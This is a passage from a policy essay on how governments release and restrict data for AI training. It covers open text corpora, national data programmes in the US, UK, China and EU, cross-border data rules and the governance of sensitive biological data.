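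Beraja and colleagues found no sign that trends in the two groups differed before they won their contracts, which supports their conclusion that the data caused the later difference. But a count of products is a poor measure of their quality, and the study does not measure profits. The researchers also relied on a computer to sort the software by type of customer, which was typically 72% accurate in tests. The result shows that AI training data from one use can help a firm sell products for another.

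Who received the data matters most for competition. On average, firms with data-rich contracts were about two and a half years older than those with data-poor ones, had more capital (about $35 million compared with $20 million), and had already produced more software. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for such differences when estimating the effect of the data, but in the market the larger benefit still went to firms that already had an advantage. They don't report how much business those firms' competitors lost.

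Police facial recognition is also a troubling model for other countries. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), an earlier version of the study, warns that government demand for surveillance can distort innovation, draw resources away from other work and infringe civil liberties. An increase in commercial software would not by itself justify collecting the footage.

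Restrictions can favour large firms even when the rules are the same for everyone. Suppose the second firm in the cheaper market has to use its free data inside a secure facility. Identity checks, security staff and fees cost it $10 million, and a year's wait for approval reduces its expected gross profit by $25 million. Its result is now

60 − 30 − 10 − 25 = −$5 million,

so it stays out. An established firm with five projects can share the security staff among them, and it has other products to sell while it waits. A rule meant to stop misuse would have protected the established firm from competition without anyone intending it.

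Small biology companies are likely to face a similar problem under tiered access. They may lack their own biosafety committee, and they could run out of money before a slow reviewer decides.

A data provider can reduce this disadvantage without weakening its checks. It could offer small firms an independent biosafety committee, accept one identity check for several datasets, and charge according to a firm's size. Celera's prices varied widely by type of customer, so charging different fees for the same data is practical. Deadlines for the provider's decisions would also help small firms most, since they are least able to wait.

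Restrictions on the most dangerous virus data are partly meant to keep the number of users small, so some loss of competition may be worth accepting. Even then, the provider should choose users by how safely they can handle the data. Large companies are not necessarily more careful than small ones, and if the provider uses size to judge which firms to trust, the restriction will exclude firms without making anyone safer.

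An exclusive deal restricts access further, because it shuts out competitors no matter how well they would protect the data. A government may still be tempted to offer one, since a company will pay more, or do more of the cleaning and labelling, if nobody else can use the result. But the company can keep its advantage after the deal ends, because it still has a trained model, experienced staff and customers who may not want to switch.

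Williams's results are a reason to be wary even of short exclusive periods. Celera's terms covered each gene for two years at most, but their effects were still visible in 2009. The plan to let scientists keep publicly subsidised measurements private for one or two years while they seek a patent carries a similar risk, although some might not take part without that delay. A government could offer the delay only to those who show they need it, or pay participants more to release their measurements immediately.

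## Public data and the makers of general-purpose models

Free data attracts few competitors when other costs are high, as in the expensive market in the earlier example of market entry. Public text and records could therefore support a rival to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other makers of general-purpose models only if such data accounts for much of what makes their models good, or if a government could also supply the other things that do.

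### What the largest companies have besides public text

Developers train a general-purpose model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text and code. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing a program, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeed. Books, court decisions and web pages are mostly useful for pretraining.

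Much recent progress has come from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz's *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in ability but almost no change in loss. For example, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The index scores come from slightly different test set-ups, so small gaps mean little.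 Still, better public text would not have produced the differences in ability between these models.

Computing power matters in both stages, though the final training run may need less of it than outsiders assumed. According to Radar Digital, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set records, and Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says computing power remains an important foundation for AI research (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A company has to run many experiments to find a better algorithm, and a rival that sees only the finished model does not learn which experiments worked.

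*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason why better algorithms may not help small developers catch up. It finds that the gains from new algorithms may depend on scale, so a method that saves a great deal of computing in a huge training run might save little in a small one. If so, algorithmic progress has helped the developers with the most computing power more than it has helped everyone else.

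The large companies also have four kinds of data that a government cannot easily supply.

**Licensed content.** Newspapers and publishers own much of the best recent writing. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, reported in 2024 that nearly 14% of the most popular websites blocked the crawler of Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages for others to use. Some owners probably hoped to sell their content to AI companies instead. A government could buy licences too, and Norway has started working towards this. Brygfjeld (2025), in a presentation to European librarians, described a government mandate to negotiate with the owners of newspapers and literature. The talks cover which content to include, who may use it and for what, how to license the resulting models, and how much to pay. Norway has a small publishing industry, however. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester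 and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that paying the people who wrote the text in a typical pretraining dataset would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages.

**User interactions.** A company with a popular assistant can see what people ask for and which answers fail, and can train on conversations where its terms allow. Researchers have published WildChat, a set of 1 million conversations with ChatGPT, but it covers only the period in which they were collected. A government without a popular assistant would have to persuade people to donate their conversations, many of which are private.

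**Commissioned expert data.** Companies pay programmers, scientists and lawyers to write difficult tasks and judge the answers. This is the easiest of the four for a government to copy, since it already employs or funds many such experts. But it would have to keep paying, because a set of tasks becomes less useful once models can do them all.

A developer can use a strong model to write training examples for the next one. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, but the rules are complicated. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that the model's developers used leading models such as Claude and GPT to write code and the user's messages in training conversations, but used only open-weight models to write the assistant's replies. An audit still found two places where text from the leading models had entered the training data.

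### Models trained on open text

Several groups have tested how capable a model developers can build using text that anyone may legally use. Kandpal and colleagues assembled the Common Pile, eight terabytes of English text and code from 30 sources, all either out of copyright or under a licence that permits any use. Public bodies wrote or paid for a good deal of it, though it isn't a government project. It includes US regulations, patents, 40 million pages of American court decisions, British parliamentary debates and medical papers from an NIH archive.

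Kandpal and colleagues compared the quality of the Common Pile with that of other datasets by training otherwise identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on a cleaned version of the Common Pile scored higher on every test than the models trained on three other openly licensed collections. Compared with the model trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered set of ordinary web pages, it scored higher on tests of scientific and academic knowledge but lower on most others. It was noticeably worse at everyday common sense, perhaps because people rarely put open licences on blogs about hobbies or sport. Public records cannot easily fill that gap. Patents, the second-largest source in the Common Pile, read so unlike normal writing that Kandpal and colleagues expected to have to adjust how much of each source they used.

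They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's Llama 1, on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at code. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, roughly matched Llama 2 and two similar models, which date from 2023 and 2024. But Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025 trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests.

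Common Corpus is larger than the Common Pile and covers more languages. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) report in *Common Corpus* that it contains about 2 trillion tokens, of which about a fifth (407 billion) come from government, legal and financial documents. They trained two small models on it and found them comparable to other multilingual models of their size. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on Common Corpus did worse than one trained on the Common Pile, but the tests were in English and much of Common Corpus is in other languages, so we can't infer much from the result about its value for French or German.

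A third collection, described in *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), contains 242 billion tokens of text from books in Harvard's library, cleaned and documented for reuse. The books are carefully edited prose, but they amount to less than 1% of the tokens Qwen3 8B was trained on.

Together the three collections contain at most about 3.2 trillion tokens, and fewer once duplicates are removed. According to Langlais and colleagues, recent models whose developers disclose the amount of training data used between 14 and 36 trillion. Developers can train on good text several times, but each repetition helps less. The second Comma model was trained on some sources as many as 16 times, and Kandpal and colleagues think this probably limited its performance.

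Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, avoided this shortage by using a looser standard. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of publicly available text, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even after the text was collected, but did not require an open licence for the rest. They reported results close to the best among fully open models on multilingual tests. Apertus is the best evidence so far that public institutions can train a large model from start to finish.

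A rule of thumb gives a rough idea of how these projects compare with the leading companies:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The costs below assume, for illustration, that a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma (second model) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | $0.1 million |
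| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | $2.4 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $9 million |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Not published | Not published | Under 10²⁶ | Under $140 million |

By this estimate, a training run at the 10²⁶ limit uses about 1,200 times as much computing as the second Comma model and 16 times as much as Apertus. Many governments could pay for such a run, but the estimate leaves out experiments, failed runs, staff, data and the computers that serve users, and a newcomer would struggle with these.

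Nobody has published a direct comparison of Comma with the leading models of December 2026, but the gap must be very wide, since a small model from 2025 already beats it. Most of the gap comes from Comma's small size and short training rather than its use of only openly licensed text, because open text did about as well as unlicensed text on many tests when training was equal. The licensing restriction would matter more for a much larger model, because there is not enough open text to train one.

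By Raschka's calculation, mentioned earlier, the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones. But a developer can publish a model's weights while keeping its training data private, so these models don't show that open text is enough to train a model that good.

### What libraries hold and release

Libraries could add to the supply of public data. The Austrian National Library has digitised about 3.8 million objects and lets anyone view them free of charge (Österreichische Nationalbibliothek, 2026). But a collection that people can only read page by page is not yet useful for training. A summer 2026 survey of Europe's national libraries by CENL, the librarians' association, covered only text available for computational reuse "beyond ordinary item-level browsing". Its call for responses, *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026), defined a text dataset broadly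 enough to include a bulk download, an API or a controlled access arrangement.

*Text Datasets and AI Models in European National Libraries* (Lu, Ridge and Moreux, 2026), released in September, gives the first results of a survey on how the libraries' text datasets relate to commercial and non-commercial AI models. The survey's organisers plan a white paper on how libraries create, publish and govern these datasets. One reason for the survey is that AI companies are not waiting for official datasets. Many libraries have seen automated programs copy text from their websites, sometimes slowing the sites for readers. Offering the text as a bulk download could spare libraries this traffic.

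Google already has some of the text that libraries might release. Since 2011 it has helped the Austrian library digitise 753,000 out-of-copyright works, about a fifth of the library's digitised total, under a non-exclusive agreement. The Harvard collection also relied on Google Books, whose staff helped the project retrieve the volumes and made it possible to release them. A public release of these books therefore adds little for Google and benefits its competitors more, including large ones. *Institutional Books 1.0* acknowledges gifts from Microsoft and OpenAI to the Harvard project. The gifts were unrestricted, but they suggest that large companies do not regard free public text as a threat.

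### Who gains from free text

The ODI argues that broad access to data supports a diverse and competitive market. When websites restrict access to their data, a large company can use the data it has stockpiled, pay for a licence or fight a lawsuit, while a small competitor or a university can do none of these. The ODI therefore wants governments to fund large, well-curated datasets, open up more of their own data, and find ways to open privately held data. Open Future, a European think tank, has proposed public data commons, in which trusted intermediaries would make private companies' data available for uses in the public interest. Because the aim is to benefit everyone, the commons may set conditions on how the data is used.

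Good evidence supports the ODI's point about legal risk. Developers who train on unlicensed text often cannot publish it. Langlais and colleagues list datasets and models that their creators withdrew after complaints, including the Dutch model GEITje. Many of these developers were individuals or small research groups. Public text with clear rights lets such people publish their data and keep it online, which is valuable even if their models never compete with Claude.

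Smaller languages provide some evidence on competition. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in 30 languages and compared their scores with the amount of text in each language in two large public web collections. Open-weight models' scores were closely correlated with the amount of text (0.78), while two commercial models did as well in languages with little web text as in those with a lot. More public text in Maltese, for instance, might therefore help open models most, because their makers have not found another way to make up for the shortage. This is only a correlation, though, and languages with plenty of web text also tend to have more speakers and more research.

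The test also supports the sceptics, who think free data mostly saves money for companies that already have computing power. The makers of the commercial models had managed without much public text in those languages, so the lack of it was not what protected them from competition. Those companies can also use any new public text. Less than 2% of the pages from FineWeb's 1,000 largest websites also appear in Common Corpus, partly because open material often sits in PDF files that web crawlers miss. A company that has trained mainly on web pages would therefore find a lot of new text in Common Corpus.

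The results so far favour the sceptics on whether free text alone can produce a rival to the largest companies. Models trained on it are comparable to those of 2023 and 2024, and recent progress has come mostly from other ingredients. The ODI's case is stronger for other kinds of competition. A firm that wants to sell a legal assistant can fine-tune a good open-weight model on public court decisions instead of pretraining its own, at a cost much closer to that of the cheap market in the entry example.

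### Terms a government could attach

A government need not offer the same deal to everyone. It has four main options, which it can combine.

| Term | Whom it favours | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Free use for all | Anyone who can use the data, and especially firms with computing power | No enforcement needed |
| Fees for large firms | Small firms, and taxpayers if the large firms pay | Contracts, audits of training records |
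| Duty to share models or improvements | Newcomers and researchers who build on others' work | Licence terms, checks on what users publish |
| Data bundled with public computing | Developers without their own computers | Conditions on each grant of machine time |

The most a government can charge a company for data is what the company would spend to get similar data elsewhere. Suppose a dataset costs $50 million to make and would save each of five large firms $30 million. A fee of $10 million each would cover the cost and leave every firm $20 million better off. If the government charged each firm $40 million, the firms would collect the data themselves. Google would pay almost nothing for copies of books it has already scanned.

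The threshold for the fee is also hard to set. A fee that applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Annual revenue is a better guide to who can pay, and is harder to reduce with a better algorithm than training compute is. A large company could still buy the data through a small one unless the contract forbade it.

Charging large firms for government data would also make it ineligible for open collections such as the Common Pile, which accepts only licences that allow use for any purpose and so leaves out everything marked non-commercial. Small developers would then lose the convenience of getting the data in one clean package. A government also cannot charge for the right to use text that is out of copyright. It could charge only for bulk delivery of such text, under a contract that stops the buyer from passing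 the files on.

A duty to share raises the question of whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, which courts have not settled. The Tamil developers hold that a model is neither a copy nor an adaptation of its training data, but *Agaram 2.5B* admits that this is only a position. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), which describes a model that reads medical trials, takes a more cautious approach. Its author found no clear answer on whether weights trained on restrictively licensed articles may be released, and 1,226 of the 2,657 training articles had restrictive terms or stated no licence. The author therefore kept the model trained on the most articles private and released one fine-tuned on fewer. A vague duty to share could thus reduce sharing, since the people most likely to obey it are also those most likely to publish.

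Clearer wording would help. The Tamil developers used an Indian text-recognition model whose licence counts any model trained substantially on its output as a derivative. A government could write a similar clause for its data, but a large company would probably refuse to publish a whole model in exchange for a small part of its training text. All 407 billion tokens of government and legal text in Common Corpus would make up about 1% of a 36-trillion-token training set, so the company would leave them out. Rivals who accepted the terms would then have some data that the company lacked, but not much of an advantage.

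Asking companies to share their improvements to the data would be more realistic. A company that corrects scanning errors in a million library books could return the corrected text without revealing how it trains its models. The library could check that the company had returned the text, and everyone who used the collection later would benefit.

A fee or a duty to share is hard to enforce once someone has downloaded the data. Kandpal and colleagues note that tracing a model's output back to particular training documents is still an open research problem, so a government could rarely prove a breach by examining a finished model. It would need the right to inspect training records, which companies guard closely.

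Bundling data with public computing avoids much of this problem, because the operator controls the machine. It can check who is applying and withhold further machine time from a developer who breaks the terms. The arrangement also offers computing power, which the largest companies do not need but their potential rivals do. But the public data has to be worth having. Masanès (2026) argues in *Europe's AI runs on web data it does not control* that Europe is spending tens of billions of euros of public money on computing power while neither funding nor governing the web data to go with it. By December 2026, 24 organisations had signed a declaration asking public authorities to treat the crawling, storage and indexing of the web as public infrastructure.

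A government that provides computing time along with public data has to decide whether to put most of that time into one training run of 10²⁶ operations or share it among many smaller projects. The single large run has the best chance of producing a rival to the leading companies, but it depends on one team having algorithms and training tasks as good as theirs. Many smaller grants would suit firms and universities that want to adapt existing models to medicine, law or a neglected language, where public data adds more.

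## What governments are building and whom they let in

In the United States, the Genesis Mission concentrates public computing and data on a few large scientific goals, while the National AI Research Resource gives many researchers a small share each. Britain, China and the European Union have their own programmes, and the rules on who may take part vary widely.

| Programme | What it offers | Who may use it | Progress so far |
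|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | Federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models on one platform | National laboratories and vetted partners | Partnership agreements; first demonstration due in August 2026 |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Computing time, models and datasets | Researchers and teachers based in the US | Pilot running since January 2024 |
| Dataset value programme (US) | Funding to improve existing scientific datasets | Research communities | Announced in July 2026 |
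| National Data Library (UK) | One gateway to public-sector data | Anyone, for the open data | Launched in June 2026 |
| AI Biosecurity Lab (UK) | Tools for detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines | The lab and its partners | Announced in October 2026 |
| National dataset platform (China) | A catalogue of datasets for training AI | 516 institutions had passed its checks by the end of May 2026 | Over 1,700 datasets listed by August 2026 |
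| European Health Data Space (EU) | Health records, for analysis in secure facilities | Holders of a permit | In law since March 2025; research access starts in 2029 |

### American and British programmes

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, AI models and scientific data in a single platform. Companies and universities can join, but the department must vet outside users and apply rules on classified information, privacy and exports. In December 2025 the department signed agreements to collaborate with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, so the first partners included companies that already had a great deal of computing power.

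Holko, Wilbanks and Howell (2026), in *AI-Ready Biodata Is America’s Next Strategic Infrastructure*, doubt that the mission will do much for biology without better data. They argue that automated laboratories without shared formats and quality checks would only produce inconsistent data faster. As of March 2026, Congress had not funded the necessary standards. They want the government to spend tens of billions of dollars over a decade, far more than the grants of up to $50 million that DeBenedictis and colleagues propose. They defend the sum by comparing it with the roughly $27 billion the government requested for biodefence in 2026 alone, which shows that the country could afford the spending but not that the data would be worth the money.

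The National AI Research Resource is open to many more people. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot, with computing and models from federal agencies and companies, and it has supported hundreds of projects. It is still much smaller than the six-year, $2.6 billion version a federal task force proposed in 2023.

The third American programme, which NSF announced in July 2026, is meant to help research communities improve datasets from earlier projects. Many of these datasets are inaccessible to other researchers or unreadable by AI systems. Improving them should cost less than repeating the experiments, but it cannot recover details that nobody recorded. The programme is too new to have shown results.

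Britain's National Data Library also begins with existing data. The government intends to turn its data website, data.gov.uk, into "a single trusted gateway" to curated public-sector data, according to Wray's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*. A gateway makes data easier to find, but departments still have to clean the data and decide who may use it.

The AI Biosecurity Lab will build tools to spot outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's backing at up to £300 million, including £100 million from the government. The rest, up to £200 million, comes from OpenAI and Anthropic in kind, as computing, credits for using their models, trusted access and technical support. These contributions may cost the companies less to provide than the stated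 value.

The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee. Its partners gain access to powerful models that the public cannot use freely, but the announcement does not explain who can use any data the lab produces. If the lab measures how dangerous viruses behave, it will need rules on access to that data before the experiments begin.

### How many of China's datasets are public

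China publishes a running total of what it calls high-quality datasets. The official count at the end of June 2026 was around 120,000, with a combined volume of more than 1,565 petabytes, according to Zhu's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). By August the total had passed 126,000, but the national platform had published only a little over 1,700 of the datasets (about 1.3%), according to ITHome's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超 12.6 万个，总体量超 1815PB* (2026).

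The public share could be higher than 1.3%, because cities and companies may offer other datasets through their own websites or through exchanges, or lower, because data listed on the national platform is not necessarily free. To count as high-quality, a dataset must be processed, ready for training AI and able to improve a model's performance, but it does not have to be available outside the organisation that owns it. A car maker's private road recordings could qualify.

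The total is also a poor guide to usefulness. Xinhua's *선진 제조업의 핵심...中, 고품질 데이터셋 구축에 속도 낸다* (2026) reports 116,000 datasets and 960 petabytes at the end of March. By August the number of datasets had grown by about 9% and their volume by 89%, to 1,815 petabytes. That volume is more than 200,000 times the size of the Common Pile, the collection of openly licensed text described earlier, so most of it is probably video, images and sensor readings. According to Qiu's *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设* (2026), officials acknowledged in November that AI companies now care less about whether data exists than about whether it is the right data and good enough.

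Organisations that lead their industries do much of the dataset building. In 2025 China's National Data Administration and 26 ministries chose 72 of them and assigned 140 dataset projects, according to Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. On 8 June 2026 the government released an action plan that Lu (2026), in *事关数据赋能人工智能发展 国家层面首次系统部署*, describes as the first systematic national plan for supplying AI with data.

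An April draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026) mostly describes a market for datasets. Owners would sell them through exchanges, by subscription or to order, and could use them as security for loans. Government departments would set aside money to buy data, partly to encourage others to buy it too. The draft also encourages public-interest organisations to release basic datasets as public goods, but gives this far less space.

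This approach reduces the risk of crowding out, but a start-up has to pay for data that an American one might download free from the Protein Data Bank. The government is also investing in labelling. Zhu reports that seven pilot cities employ about 140,000 people to label data, and under the draft plan, experts would do more of this work.

China is opening some government data. Its national register listed more than 300,000 public data resources, products and services by August 2026, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國公共數據登記超30萬項 覆蓋97大類* (2026). Organisations can search the register and post requests. But officials plan to have authorised entities develop and use much of this data, as MLex's *China to unlock government data to fuel AI, emerging industries* (2026) reports. The effect on competition will depend on which entities officials authorise, as it did with police camera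 footage.

Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, warns that the system also serves political control. Official standards require a dataset to have a "correct" viewpoint and to exclude content that violates socialist core values. Data exchanges verify their users and log every transaction, and under a 2021 law the exchanges must give data to the police and security agencies on demand. Hoffman relies mainly on laws, standards and plans, so she shows what officials can do but not how often they do it. The political rules could badly distort a dataset used to train a chatbot, but they would matter little for one about welding robots.

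### Europe's permits

The European Union's common data spaces are shared rules and technical connections for particular sectors, such as health, farming and transport. The data usually stays with whoever holds it. In its Data Union Strategy of November 2025, the European Commission aims to link these spaces to the EU's public AI computing centres through "data labs" that help developers find and prepare data.

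The health data space has the most detailed terms. A researcher or company will apply to a national body for a permit. The body can grant one for purposes such as scientific research and training algorithms, but not for marketing or setting insurance premiums. Permit holders will work inside a trusted research environment. The body normally has three months to decide, with a possible extension of three more, while American users of dbGaP have no guaranteed deadline.

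Access for research will begin in March 2029 for most kinds of records and in March 2031 for genetic data. That is a long wait for AI developers, but hospitals need much of that time to convert their records to a common format. From 2034, countries outside the EU can apply to join if they give European researchers equivalent access to their own data.

### Rivalry between states

Biosecurity rules are meant to keep data from people who might build a weapon. Governments also restrict data to keep rival states from gaining an economic, military or intelligence advantage, and in those cases a user's country matters more than their intentions.

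In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access data, including the genetic records in dbGaP. The rule depends on the institution's location, not the scientist's nationality, so a Chinese scientist at an American university could still apply for data.

A Justice Department rule that took effect the same month covers private companies as well. It restricts transactions that would give those six countries, or people and firms closely tied to them, access to large amounts of Americans' personal data.

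| Kind of data | Rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as protein measurements | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |

The Justice Department rule bans the sale of any of this data to the people and firms it covers. It also bans any other deal that would give them access to genomes or other molecular data in bulk. For the remaining categories, a company may hire staff, use suppliers or accept investment from those countries if it meets security requirements. The rule also covers de-identified data.

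This rule and the Biosecurity Data Levels cover different data, so neither could replace the other. The Justice Department's definition of human molecular data excludes data about pathogens found in people's samples, while the proposed levels cover viruses but not human genomes. A country that wanted to guard against both espionage and bioweapons would need two sets of rules, and a laboratory studying how a virus affects patients might have to follow both.

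China limited exports of its own genetic data before the United States did. Foreign organisations must work with a Chinese partner, and rules in force since July 2023 require a security review before genome sequences from more than 500 people are shared with them. Some Chinese rules in other fields are becoming clearer. Shanghai now applies a citywide "negative list", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *National pilot for intl data cooperation launched in Shanghai* (2026). Such a list names the data that needs official clearance before it leaves the country, so companies can export other data more easily.

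### Do open databases help foreign competitors?

Holko and colleagues write that China regularly imports data from America's public biological archives. Since China limits what data leaves its own archives, American taxpayers seem to be paying for research by a competitor that shares little data in return.

Holko and colleagues' complaint is partly out of date, because the NIH had closed one of the three archives they name, dbGaP, to Chinese institutions 11 months before they wrote. The other two, GenBank and the Sequence Read Archive, hold large amounts of data that anyone can download. Holko and colleagues do not estimate how much Chinese companies have gained from them, or how much American companies have lost as a result.

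A country that shares its data with foreign developers can also benefit from the models they build. ByteDance trained Protenix, one of the models built to match AlphaFold 3, on molecular structures that American taxpayers had helped pay for. It released Protenix under a licence that allows commercial use, so an American start-up can use it free of charge.

Open archives also receive data from abroad. In January 2020, a team led by Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, shared the genome that let Moderna begin designing its COVID-19 vaccine. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day, so the example does not prove that China's government favours sharing. But it shows what other countries can lose if scientists stop sharing across borders.

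Closing an American archive such as GenBank might not keep its contents from China. GenBank exchanges data daily with partner archives in Europe and Japan, so a Chinese user could download most of the same sequences there. To check users' nationalities, GenBank would have to make everyone register, including Americans.

As a rough calculation, suppose every partner agreed to shut China out of an archive that grows each year by 10% of its present size, with Chinese laboratories supplying 15% of the new data. Suppose too that the archive's usefulness rises with the square root of its size, as Amazon's forecasts improved with more weeks of sales. China would keep a copy of the present archive and its own new data, while everyone else would lose only China's contributions.

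| Years after closing | Loss of usefulness for China | Loss for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | 24% | 4% |

China loses more in this example, so a government that cares mainly about its lead might close the archive. But closing it leaves both sides with a worse archive, which matters to a government that cares about curing diseases. China's disadvantage also grows slowly, because it already has the old data. If Europe and Japan kept their copies open, China would lose almost nothing, and the Americans could lose China's contributions.

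The case for excluding rivals is stronger for data that one country pays for and has not yet released. Just Security's *America's Key to Biotechnology Leadership?* proposes that the US government commission new biological datasets for training AI and offer them only to vetted American researchers and companies, so no foreign partner would hold a copy. But this would also exclude scientists in allied countries, who might have contributed their own measurements. The EU's offer of equivalent access is a better model because it gives other countries a reason to open their data.

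### Release and restriction in one system

Some proposals would use the same infrastructure to share more data and to control the riskiest data. In 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it, recommended a Web of Biological Data. This would give researchers a single place to access the datasets that federal agencies fund. No law had created it when Judd wrote about it in May 2026.

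At present, someone studying the diversity of microbes may have to use ten or more databases with different formats and approval procedures. Judd proposes that the Department of Energy begin with a pilot that links several agencies' data. Each agency would keep its own files, and researchers would search them all through one interface. A standard data-use agreement would have three levels:

1. For most data, users would accept the terms with a click.
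2. For data that might identify people or that has commercial value, an accredited institution or registered company would confirm that they work there.
3. For the most sensitive data, users would meet extra conditions suited to the risk, such as ethical approval for human genomes or biosafety credentials for dangerous microbes.

Judd argues that these controls would make it safe to open more data. An agency that can only publish a dataset or keep it private may keep it private, but a secure middle option would let it admit some researchers. The argument is persuasive for data that is closed today, such as veterans' health records, which Judd hopes to add later. It does not apply to GenBank, which is already open and would gain mainly from better labels.

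He also points out that individually harmless datasets might together identify a patient or reveal how a pathogen works. Anyone can already download open datasets and combine them, so managed access prevents a dangerous combination only if it covers at least one of the datasets involved. Someone therefore has to identify these combinations before the agencies release all the parts.

Bringing data together creates its own risk. Suppose ten agencies each hold a tenth of the sensitive data, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing its share to a thief. On average, thieves take 2% of the data a year. A single system with the same 2% chance of a breach also loses 2% on average, but it loses everything at once. If the combined data could do three times as much harm as the separate parts, the single system would have to cut its chance of a breach to

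2% ÷ 3 = 0.67%

a year to be equally safe.

Judd's design lowers this risk by leaving the files with each agency, although a stolen login might still open several collections. The design also allows shared monitoring, which could detect one person taking a suspicious piece from each of ten archives. That pattern would be hard to detect if the archives were unconnected.

Judd's main example of what linked data can achieve is UK Biobank, whose records have supported more than 18,000 papers. The listings of those records on Alibaba, a month before his memo appeared, show how such a system can fail. He proposes to test the American system on a small scale first. A useful pilot would measure attempted leaks and waiting times as well as the number of datasets it linked.

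Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose two new institutions instead of one shared portal. The federal data office mentioned earlier would control access to risky biological datasets, and AI developers would have to disclose more about the biological data they train on. Companies have been secretive about what they filter out and would resist publishing a full list, but they could give it to the office in confidence.

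The second institution, a National Institute for Bioresilience, would be a public-private partnership with its own data and computing power. It would build advanced biological AI, study new threats and speed up work on vaccines and drugs. The institute could give a government functional data that private firms have little reason to produce. It would also probably create some of the most dangerous data in the country, since studying a threat can mean measuring what makes a pathogen spread or resist treatment.

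### Can one body promote and police the same data?

An office that both releases and restricts data can weigh the two aims together, and its staff know the data well. But American regulators with similar double duties have a poor record. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics accused it of being too close to the industry until Congress split it up in 1974. In 1996, after a fatal airliner crash, Congress took away the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote air travel. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the Interior Department broke up the agency that both leased offshore oilfields and inspected the rigs.

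Critics faulted these agencies for being too lenient. A data office could also be too strict, because people will blame it for a leak but may never hear of the vaccine that a rejected applicant would have designed. Some duty to promote research is therefore useful. The proposed Pathogen Data Board would avoid a conflict of interest by not running research programmes itself, but its members might have little to lose by rejecting applications.

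How an office measures success may show which of its duties it puts first. China's National Data Administration promotes datasets, sets standards for them and supervises the national platform. It regularly announces the number and volume of datasets built, but outsiders can't tell from these figures how many it should have withheld or how many people use the rest. Judging an American office by similar totals would encourage it to release data too freely, while judging it only by leaks would encourage it to refuse applications.

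Under Judd's plan, the national laboratories would run the portal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop labels describing each dataset's risks, and a White House subcommittee would write the access rules. The subcommittee would include security agencies as well as the agencies that produce the data. But agencies would volunteer datasets for the pilot, so an agency that disliked the rules could withhold its most sensitive data. The Department of Energy would also run the portal while relying on the same kinds of data for the Genesis Mission, which gives it a reason to favour quick release.

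Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' two institutions separate the duties more clearly, provided the data office can overrule the institute. If the institute wanted to measure which mutations make bird flu spread between people, the office would need the power to classify the data beforehand and to stop the experiment if it would be too risky even in a secure facility. The institute's corporate partners should have no say in those decisions, since some would want the results.

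One body could still run the computers, check identities and help researchers use the data, because these tasks benefit from shared expertise. A separate body should decide how risky each dataset is and hear appeals from people refused access. Both would need to publish their refusals, delays and leaks so that Congress could see whether they were allowing too much access or too little.
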